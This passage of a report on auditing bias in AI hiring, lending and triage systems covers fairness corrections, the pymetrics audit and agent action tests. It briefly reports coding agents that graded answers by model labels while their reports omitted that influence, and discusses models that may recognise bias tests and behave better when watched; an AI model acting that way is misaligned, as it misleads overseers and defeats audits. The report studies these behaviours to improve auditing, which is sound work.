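The developer divides the records into three parts: one to train the model, one to choose settings such as cut-offs, and one to test the model only once, at the end. All of a person's applications belong in the same part, as do all swapped copies of a record. If the records cover several years, the latest ones make the best test set because they probably most resemble future applications.

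Choosing settings on the training data can reverse a result. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted cut-offs to equalize selection rates in eight evaluations, from loans to school results. One model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicted pupils' results in maths. With cut-offs chosen on the training data, the gap between girls and boys grew from 23.5 to 36.3 percentage points. With cut-offs chosen on separate records, it shrank to 0.7 points. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores for those pupils were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. (The dataset has only 395 pupils, so all these figures are rough.)

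Results from very small groups can also be misleading. Narla's test data from COMPAS included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The gap between the most and least favoured groups seemed to widen from 54.5 to 71.4 points after the adjustment, but among groups of at least 30 people it narrowed from 38.5 to 18.7. The model may still treat the smaller groups unfairly, but eight people are too few to tell.

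Measuring only one kind of gap is risky because a correction can shrink it while widening another. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on three standard datasets. The table shows some of the gaps between groups, in percentage points. A false negative here is a person who merits the favourable outcome but doesn't get it.

| Dataset and attribute | Selection rates, before | Selection rates, after | False negative rates, before | False negative rates, after |
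|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 18.1 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 21.8 |
| Census income, race | 9.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 | 34.8 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 | 13.7 | 23.6 | 11.3 |
| Credit default, age | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

A developer who checked only selection rates would have considered the first row a success, even though the gap in false negative rates more than doubled.

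Results also depend on chance. For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran correction methods on five datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test records ten times. They found that fairness varied surprisingly from one split to the next. Their smallest dataset, the firefighters' exam results from the *Ricci* case, had only 118 entries.

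The developer should train the corrected model several times. Suppose five runs give gaps of 2, 9, 4, 12 and 3 points. The average is 6, but the agent will use only one of these models, so the developer should measure the gap of the chosen model on the untouched data.

### How the methods compared before 2025

Friedler and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. They also found that many fairness measures rose and fell together, so a method designed for one often did well on others, though the table above shows that a developer can't rely on this.

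Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods, including reweighting and adversarial debiasing, on eight prediction tasks. They used 11 measures of predictive performance, such as accuracy, and four of fairness. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of the scenarios tested, while performance fell significantly in 53%. Both got worse in 25%. The best method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios, and which method worked depended on the task, the model, the protected attribute and the measures.

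Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, suspected that many such comparisons were unfair to the simplest method, separate cut-offs. A complicated correction may look better only because it starts from a more accurate model. It may also leave part of the gap in place, whereas researchers usually set the cut-offs to remove the whole gap, which reduces accuracy more.

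To separate these effects, they chose new cut-offs for each corrected model purely for accuracy, which undoes the correction as far as changing cut-offs can. They called this "unprocessing", and it shows how good a model's underlying scores are. On each of five large US census datasets, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of model type and correction method. They picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They then set a separate cut-off for each racial group to reach each possible gap in error rates.

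Across 11 tests and about 11,000 models in total, this single model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result fits an earlier theorem that adjusting a model's cut-offs is close to the best way of equalizing error rates if its scores are close to the best possible predictions. Correction methods were still sometimes useful, because on three of the five census datasets the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one.

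Cruz and Hardt measured only gaps in error rates, and only on tabular data, so their result may not apply to language models. They didn't test Kamiran and Calders's reweighting or Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, so the result doesn't show that cut-offs beat those methods.

### What separate cut-offs require

Making a model's error rates exactly equal across groups can require deciding some cases by lottery. Suppose that when a model wrongly advances 10% of unsuited applicants in each group, it correctly advances 80% of suited applicants in group A but only 70% in group B. To make both rates equal without advancing more unsuited people, the developer has to make decisions about group A less accurate. One way is to use the model's score for a random six in seven of group A's applicants and advance 10% of the rest at random. Group A's rate for suited applicants is then 6/7 × 80%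 + 1/7 × 10% = 70%. An employer would struggle to justify that to a suited applicant who lost the draw. Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates can avoid the lottery, as a tolerance of 5 points did in an example by Cruz and Hardt.

The main objection to separate cut-offs for each group is still that they require the protected attribute when a decision is made. US hiring law probably forbids using it at that point, and it may be missing anyway. A model corrected during training doesn't need the attribute to make decisions.

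However, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that such a model generally loses more accuracy for the same reduction in the selection gap. It can also still treat groups differently through proxies, as their long-hair example showed.

A developer who can't use separate cut-offs for each group in the released agent can still try them on test data where people's groups are known. Suppose the original model with separate cut-offs is 84% accurate, and the corrected model, with the same gap between groups, is 81% accurate. Those 3 points are roughly the accuracy lost by not using group membership when deciding, unless the developer has tuned the correction badly. If the corrected model is only 70% accurate, bad tuning is more likely to be the cause.

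### Newer comparisons

Simson and colleagues compared seven methods, including adversarial debiasing and separate cut-offs, using five random divisions of each dataset and 5,440 models in all. The rankings changed considerably from one dataset to another. Many corrections had almost no effect, changing a measure by no more than 0.01. Most methods' effect on equalized odds depended strongly on how accurately the other features revealed the protected attribute, so the proxy check on the training data is useful here too. Simson and colleagues don't appear to have brought the methods to the same level of fairness before ranking them, so their result doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt's.

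Li and colleagues tested whether language models could replace conventional ones for this work. They described each person in a sentence and had GPT-4o-mini make the prediction, usually after reading 16 examples chosen to reduce bias. On average, eight conventional corrections left gaps 48% to 60% smaller than eight such prompting methods, with 11% higher accuracy. GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 did no better overall on the census data. An agent scoring applications stored as tables may therefore do better to call a corrected conventional model than to judge them itself.

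Narla's results suggest checking the original gap before correcting anything. Adjusting cut-offs narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, or in 13 of 14 when the tiny groups were excluded. Where the gap had been below 5 points, the adjustment widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Four cases from two loan datasets are weak evidence, but they show that an unnecessary correction can do harm.

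Most of these comparisons treat the recorded labels as correct. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of ten methods, is an exception because it includes a real dataset with two labels for each person, one of them biased. Employers could create a similar dataset by having a second panel relabel part of the test set.

### Equality that helps nobody

Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 qualified applicants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B. A correction that raises group A's figure to 25 closes the gap, but it makes 15 people in group A worse off and helps nobody in group B. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that it happens because common fairness measures only compare groups, so a correction can satisfy them by harming people. They add that researchers in the field don't currently do the measurement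 or analysis needed to justify such harm.

In Narla's test on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the share of borrowers the model expected to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more people at every income level. The adjustment contributed to this rise both by equalizing the groups and by changing the model's goal from overall accuracy to balancing the two kinds of error.

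A correction levels down when it makes one group worse off without helping another. If an employer has 50 interviews to offer, giving more to group B means giving fewer to group A, but this isn't levelling down because group B benefits. The release test should therefore show each group's error rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups. The developer can decide in advance to reject, for example, any correction that raises one group's false negative rate by more than 2 points without lowering another's.

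### Subgroups inside a fair total

A model can treat two groups equally on average while failing some of their members. Suppose a hiring model misses 200 of 1,000 suitable male applicants and 200 of 1,000 suitable female applicants, so a comparison of men and women shows no gap. Suppose it also misses 144 of the 900 women without a career break (16%) and 56 of the 100 women with one (56%).

Checking every subgroup separately is impractical. A subgroup's definition can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute, so ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible definitions. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues study a stricter standard that applies a criterion, such as equal false positive rates, to a huge or infinite collection of subgroups. The subgroups must have fairly simple definitions, since otherwise any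 list of people the model got wrong could count as one. Their training algorithm is guaranteed to meet the standard if it can solve ordinary learning problems perfectly, which real software can't always do.

A simpler check for a release test is to train a small decision tree to predict which qualified applicants the model rejects. The developer trains the tree on half the test records, then uses the other half to measure error rates for the subgroups the tree finds. Separate records are needed because the worst of thousands of subgroups will look bad by chance alone.

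### A population unlike the test data

Suppose a model advances 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, whatever their group. In the test data, half of each group is experienced, so the model advances 40% of each group. The employer then uses it in another city, where 75% of group A's applicants and 25% of group B's are experienced. The model hasn't changed, but it now advances 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60.

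If the developer expects this change, they can imitate it by weighting the test data. Each experienced member of group B gets a weight of 0.5 and each inexperienced member 1.5, and these weights are reversed for group A. This method assumes that experienced applicants in the two cities are otherwise alike. A more reliable check is to run the agent on recent applications from the new city without letting it act.

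Artificially balanced test sets cause a similar problem. The first screening agent in this report advanced 80% of suited applicants and 10% of unsuited ones in both groups. If a test set has equal numbers of suited and unsuited applicants in each group, the agent advances 45% of both groups and appears to satisfy demographic parity. Among the actual applicants, it advanced 52% of group A and 31% of group B. Li and colleagues found that several earlier studies of language models had used such balanced test sets. When they switched from a balanced test set to one with the census data's natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates rose by 138%.

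### Four million applications through one vendor

Pymetrics, which built hiring models for employers, tried to remove bias from every model, and its overall figures looked acceptable. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

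Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random players in its database, so an applicant's score in effect reflected how much they played like those employees. The company recommended anyone who scored at least 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to consider them further.

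Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was about 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had reached a similar conclusion.

US guidelines assess each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 136 met both conditions. Testing so many positions produces some false alarms, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6% of those tested.

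These positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, partly because some of them were very popular and partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact and received 14.7% of their applications. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

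Sarah Bana, a co-author, explained to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, how overall figures can hide this. Suppose a model recommends 70% of one group for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of everyone else for both. If each job gets equal numbers of applications, the averages match, but the finance job has an impact ratio of 0.60. In the pymetrics data, only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so much of the masking probably came from positions with small gaps.

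The results look worse when race and sex are combined. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase comes from the method, because each group is compared with the most successful of a larger number of groups, which lowers impact ratios. The results by sex alone did little to reveal the problem, since they showed adverse impact against women in under 2% of positions.

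Race data was missing for about 60% of applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They think the true amount of adverse impact is higher than they found. The number of people affected is almost certainly higher, but the share of positions affected could be higher or lower, depending on whether applicants who didn't report their race did better or worse than those who did.

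Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine why the vendor's correction fell short, because they couldn't see how it developed the models. They point out that features with no explicit demographic information can still be proxies for it, and performance in the games may be one. The models may also have been fair on the vendor's reference data, but real applicants differed from the people in that data. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well, so their findings don't establish that any employer broke the law.

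Using one vendor also linked decisions that applicants might have assumed were separate. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for the dataset, the expected share would have been about 0.02%. The observed share was also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them.

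Bommasani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the vendor reusing a person's game results for up to 330 days and different models giving similar weight to the same traits. In rarer cases, two employers used the same model. For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

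Some of the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose. The data cannot rule this out because it contains no independent measure of ability. To explore the question, the researchers had the vendor score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to jobs related to those they had sought, they had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

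## Measuring bias in what an agent does

The pymetrics audit could rely on scores and recommendations because the models produced nothing else. An agent may also search for extra information about one applicant but not another, ask for another document, or give up sooner on a difficult case. An auditor can find these differences only by giving the agent cases and recording what it does.

### Neutral answers, unequal choices

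Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared the views that language models state about groups with the choices they make. To test for stated bias, they told a model that somebody had evacuated before a possible flood and asked the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. To test for bias in choices, they had the model write 100 characters of each gender and decide, as each character, whether to evacuate. They repeated both tests for race and political ideology, and for three other decisions, such as whether to join a protest against official advice, making 12 combinations of attribute and decision.

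GPT-4o gave significantly biased answers in one of the 12 combinations, but its characters' choices differed significantly by group in 11. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points in the answers and 55 in the choices. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed the official advice, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. The much older GPT-3 gave biased answers in all 12 combinations but made unequal choices in only two. It may have been too weak to act on a stereotype, since most of its characters made the same choice whatever their description.

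The gaps depend heavily on how the model wrote the characters. The instructions for the flood scenario asked it to describe how likely each person would be to evacuate, so a stereotype could enter the description and the later "decision" would follow it. When Li and colleagues left out that request, GPT-4o's characters no longer differed by race or gender in that scenario.

These agents also played members of a group, whereas a hiring agent judges them. An agent that plays a Black woman as a stereotype won't necessarily reject a Black woman's application, so the two kinds of bias need separate tests. An agent can also give its own users unequal help. Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) found in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that personas barely changed models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but that the models' advice on salary negotiations was markedly biased.

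### Building an action test

To test how an agent judges people, the auditor starts with matched sets, each made up of copies of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. The agent handles every copy afresh, so its action can change, unlike in the name-swap check on old task records. AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, uses six copies of each case, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

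Many of the cases should be borderline, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on an outstanding or hopeless applicant. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 models in English and Mandarin. The models showed bias by religious appearance, gender and race when the seriousness of an incident was unclear, but this bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority obvious.

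A test case written to be borderline may be easy for the model to decide. In AgentFairBench, Claude Haiku advanced 51% of the borderline job applicants but approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. A short trial run will show which cases have this problem.

The agent should receive each copy in a separate session, so that it can't compare them, and the auditor should repeat every call at least once with identical input. Repeats are necessary even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times at that setting and got two different actions.

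For each call, the auditor records the decision, any score, and whether the agent asked for more information. Scores can reveal a penalty that doesn't show in the decision, such as a higher interest rate on an approved loan. Requests for information can show that the agent demands more evidence from some groups.

It also makes sense to record effort, for example by counting how often an agent retries a failed step. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' own preferences affect their work, found in an exploratory experiment that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with more capable models, and their reports mostly didn't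 mention the labels' influence. These preferences weren't demographic, but the omissions are another reason not to rely on an agent's explanation of its actions.

### Flip rate and score spread

Two measures summarize the results. The pairwise flip rate compares one group with a reference group:

flip rate = matched sets in which the two groups get different decisions / all matched sets

The score spread covers all the groups at once:

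score spread = average over matched sets of (highest score − lowest score)

A high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean that one group does worse. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the white name advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The flip rate was 1,396/24,024, or 5.8%. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the gap in selection rates was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

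Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 15.2% and a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Seven of the 13 models released since 2024 clearly favoured Black names, and none clearly favoured white names.

If GPT-3.5-turbo's randomness had caused all its flips, they would have gone each way about equally often. About 698 of the 1,396 would have favoured the white name, with a standard error of about 19. The actual figure, 953, is more than 13 standard errors higher, so chance can't explain the gap. This comparison needs only one call per application, but the auditor needs repeated calls to measure how much of the flip rate is random.

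### The noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between groups that a model's own randomness would produce with no bias present. It is easy to calculate wrongly. Suppose an unbiased agent scores six copies of one application twice:

| Name suggests | First call | Second call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 60, reject | 64, advance | 4 |
| White woman | 65, advance | 67, advance | 2 |
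| Black man | 63, advance | 58, reject | 5 |
| Black woman | 69, advance | 64, advance | 5 |
| Hispanic man | 64, advance | 67, advance | 3 |
| Hispanic woman | 66, advance | 61, reject | 5 |

An auditor who made only the first call might conclude that the agent discriminates against white men. The second call shows the auditor that a copy's score changes by 4 points on average between calls, while the spread across the six copies is 9 points in each call. The groups therefore seem to differ by 2.25 times the noise (9 divided by 4).

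The comparison is unfair because six random numbers usually spread wider than two. Two dice differ by 1.94 on average. With six dice, the average difference between the highest and the lowest is 4.12, about 2.1 times as much, although every die is the same. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25.

In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided a six-group spread by the difference between two runs, got about 2.4, and mistook it for substantial bias. An unbiased model would have produced a ratio nearly that high.

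Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model advances an applicant with probability p, two calls disagree with probability 2p(1−p), and six calls are not all the same with probability 1 − p⁶ − (1−p)⁶. When p is 0.1, these are 18% and 47%. An auditor who compares the share of six-call sets that are not unanimous with the disagreement rate between two runs will therefore get a rate 2.6 times the noise, even if the model has no bias.

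The remedy is to compare six groups with six draws of noise. If the noise is roughly normal, an auditor can multiply the two-run difference by 2.25. Morla and colleagues avoid that assumption by measuring how far repeated scores for the same copy fall from their average. They then draw six of these deviations at random, record the spread, and repeat this many times to get the floor. The draws have to match each case's variability, because mixing steady and erratic cases makes the floor too high and can hide bias. If the names make no difference, the observed spread divided by this floor should be about 1.

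This ratio can miss a small bias that always runs in the same direction, so the auditor also needs to test whether some groups consistently score lower. If the names make no difference, the group labels within a matched set are interchangeable. The auditor calculates the gap between the highest and lowest group average scores, then repeatedly shuffles the labels within each set and recalculates the gap. The p-value is the share of 10,000 shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, with one added to both the number of such shuffles and the total. Shuffling can't test the spread of scores within a set, because changing the labels doesn't change the set's highest and lowest scores.

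### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. The test had 24 hiring cases, 12 lending cases and 12 medical triage cases. The models worked under up to five sets of instructions: a prompt to decide directly, a longer prompt to do the same, and prompts to reason first, to act out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and to decide with the option of requesting more information. Not every model did every test, and the main analysis covers 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions.

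The correction removed most of the apparent bias. In a slightly larger set of 40 results, 32 were above the noise floor under the faulty comparison and 10 under the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from a model that repeated itself almost exactly, so its noise floor was near zero and the ratio meant little. Where the floor was stable, the median ratio was 0.88. Only two results were clearly above 1, and no group scored consistently lower in either.

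The label-shuffling test found a small effect in hiring. After correction for multiple tests, four of the 34 results were significant: those for Sonnet and Llama when they decided directly, and those for Sonnet and Fable after the simulated debate. In all four, names suggesting white men had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Scores varied between groups only 16% to 31% as much as the same model's scores varied for identical input.

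A small shift in scores can matter more when many cases lie close to the cut-off. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The resulting impact ratio of 0.77 was the only one of the 34 below the four-fifths threshold. Because the test used 24 invented applicants, the result justifies a larger test but doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

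The direction matches that of the newer models in the study by Gao and colleagues, but it isn't settled. When Haiku reasoned first, Black men's names scored lowest, 4.5 points below the highest group. That was the widest gap in the study, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The shuffling test shows only that the labels matter. It doesn't guard against a chance result when the lowest of six groups is picked out afterwards. White men's names came last overall in both halves of the hiring cases, including the half that Morla and colleagues wrote later, but both halves used the same pool of names.

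Requests for information didn't differ significantly between groups. In hiring, Haiku made them in 8% to 17% of calls, depending on the group, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a near-significant difference, but a programming error had discarded two thirds of Haiku's data.

The tests could easily have missed a moderate bias. With 24 cases and two calls per copy, they had a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 noise standard deviations against one group, compared with 98% for a shift of 0.8. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases and three calls. A full run of 1,080 calls cost about $2.20 with Haiku, so most developers could afford a larger test.

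The design has more serious limits. Each decision, even the "debate", was a single model call in which no tool ran. Any request for more information went unanswered, and the model still had to decide. The test therefore can't detect an agent that searches one group's past more suspiciously, or one that interprets the same search result differently depending on the group. The names can also signal social class and immigration status as well as race and gender. Two models classified 70% and 100% of the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad, so any result for those names could reflect assumptions about immigration.

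### When a model recognizes the test

A model might recognize a bias test when it sees several applications that differ only in the name, and behave better as a result. A 2026 study by Lukk of decisions about charitable aid gave some reason to suspect this. Models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Disguising the test made the disparities several times larger.

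Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same pattern in AgentFairBench's cases. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. Some rankings were transparent, showing the same application under four names that each suggested a different race. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and the names rotated so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. No single disguised request looked like a test, but any bias would show up in the averages.

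In the transparent rankings, the models always gave a four-way tie. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical applications deserve equal ranks, so these ties don't show how a model would treat applicants who really differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran then showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the transparent rankings as bias or fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When given multiple-choice answers, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of control rankings that contained no racial contrast. The models evidently got the idea from the list of answers, so auditors should ask an open question to find out whether a model recognized a test.

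The disguised rankings showed no significant bias either. In hiring, a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four is unlikely, but the lending and triage results weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk had found. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. On a five-point scale, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones. This difference was in the same direction as in AgentFairBench but too small to be conclusive. Having the models submit decisions through a function call, as an agent would, made no detectable difference.

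A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as race. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, so an auditor should vary the order. Every smaller analysis also has to compare the groups on the same applications. In one check, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names, but Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the two sets of names had appeared on different applications. When the applications were the same, the gap was 0.01 points.

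This experiment can't establish whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour, because the recognizable rankings were also the ones with identical applications.

Hiding the test is safer, since an agent might still act differently if it recognizes one. An auditor can scatter the copies of a matched set among ordinary applications. The auditor can also use the employer's full prompt, because anti-bias instructions that work in a simplified test can fail in a realistic one.

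### Agents that play a persona

Researchers use agents with personas to simulate voters or customers, and a personal assistant may make choices for its user based on assumptions about people of the user's age or race. The main risk in both cases is that the agent's behavior follows a stereotype.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, extended the method of Li, Shirado and Das to everyday life. They took activities from a US government time-use survey and paired them with race, gender or political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 personas from each group.

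The resulting atlas contains 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. The researchers searched for these differences, dropping scenarios where early differences were small and letting the model try again up to three times. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could produce a "bias" for up to about 19% of pairings. The atlas has far more cases than that, so most are probably real differences in the personas' behaviour. But because the researchers were looking for bias, finding it in 506 of 804 cases doesn't show how often an agent would behave this way in everyday situations.

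Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona in the other political groups did. In nearly half the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

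A habit like this could harm users. An assistant that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence if there were a dispute.

When Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices came out in the same order more than 92% of the time. But both models received the personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so they also received any stereotypes in those descriptions.

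The researchers also asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review, and the answers show that a popular vote is a poor way to decide what to audit. Participants gave gender the lowest priority, even when every non-binary persona had made the same choice, and some dismissed a disparity because it matched their own stereotypes.

A persona can also affect how well an agent works. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, assigned 23 personas to three models and tested them on five kinds of task, from online shopping to database queries. Technical tasks usually changed by 2% to 5%. The largest changes came in a card game:

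| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes, but the three models don't share a pattern. The white persona scored best with DeepSeek and worst with Qwen. Seventeen of the 18 personas in the table scored below the version with no persona. That version also lacked the opening exchange used to assign a persona, so some of the drop may come from the extra text and not from the identity it mentions.

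The study reports no noise floor either. Scores on its household tasks move in steps of 2 points, which suggests there were 50 tasks. A 6-point drop would then mean failing three more of them. The results are a good reason not to give a working agent an irrelevant identity, but they are only weak evidence of which identities do harm.

### Bias that appears when agents interact

Some systems have several agents discuss a case before deciding, and the agents can influence one another. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores (2026)* proposes measuring that influence directly. The method gives one agent a demographic identity, then records how firmly that agent keeps its position and how readily the others accept it. In tests of eight open models, these measures were more stable than fairness benchmark scores, which can reverse when the prompt is reworded.

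Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested whether the bias of a group of agents can be predicted from its members. Each group used three different models to predict credit risk or income. The agents discussed each person for up to five rounds, usually until they agreed. In one arrangement they saw one another's answers from the start, and in the other each wrote a draft before seeing the others' answers. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the systems that predicted income.

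| Models | Each model alone | Open discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Across all the systems, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit, but in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

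Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The income test used 488 people. If about a third were women, as in the full dataset, each gap has a standard error of nearly 4 points. All the systems judged the same people, which makes comparisons between them more precise, but the first system's 2-point rise could still be noise.

Madigan and colleagues also report that discussion made bias up to ten times worse in extreme cases. That figure can mislead because it compares the system with each member separately. In the system with Grok and Claude, the gap in positive predictive value after open discussion was 25.6 points, about 11 times Grok's gap of 2.3 points when it worked alone. But Claude's gap when it worked alone was 27.7 points, so the group's gap had moved towards that of its most biased member without exceeding it.

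Even so, a developer can't assume that a system of three models is acceptable just because each model has acceptable gaps on its own. The developer should run the matched sets through the whole system, with the same models, speaking order and rule for settling disagreements that it will use for real applicants.

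## When an agent's decisions become its next training data

The tests described so far measure an agent at one moment. Once an agent is in use, developers often train its next version on records of its decisions, which creates a feedback loop. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the example of a hiring system that learns from biased records and recommends men. Those recommendations then become additional training data. Women whom the system keeps rejecting may also stop applying, which leaves even fewer records of them.

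### Outcomes that only an approval reveals

A lender only learns whether someone repays if it makes the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and social media moderation.

Suppose 80% of borrowers in each of two groups repay, and an agent lends to a group only while it estimates a repayment rate of at least 70%. The agent has thousands of past loans to group A, so its estimate is close to 80%. It has no past loans to group B. If three or fewer of group B's first five borrowers repay, the estimate is 60% or lower and lending to the group stops. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 26%. If the agent also rechecks its estimate after every later loan, the chance that it stops within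 the first 20 loans is about 45%.

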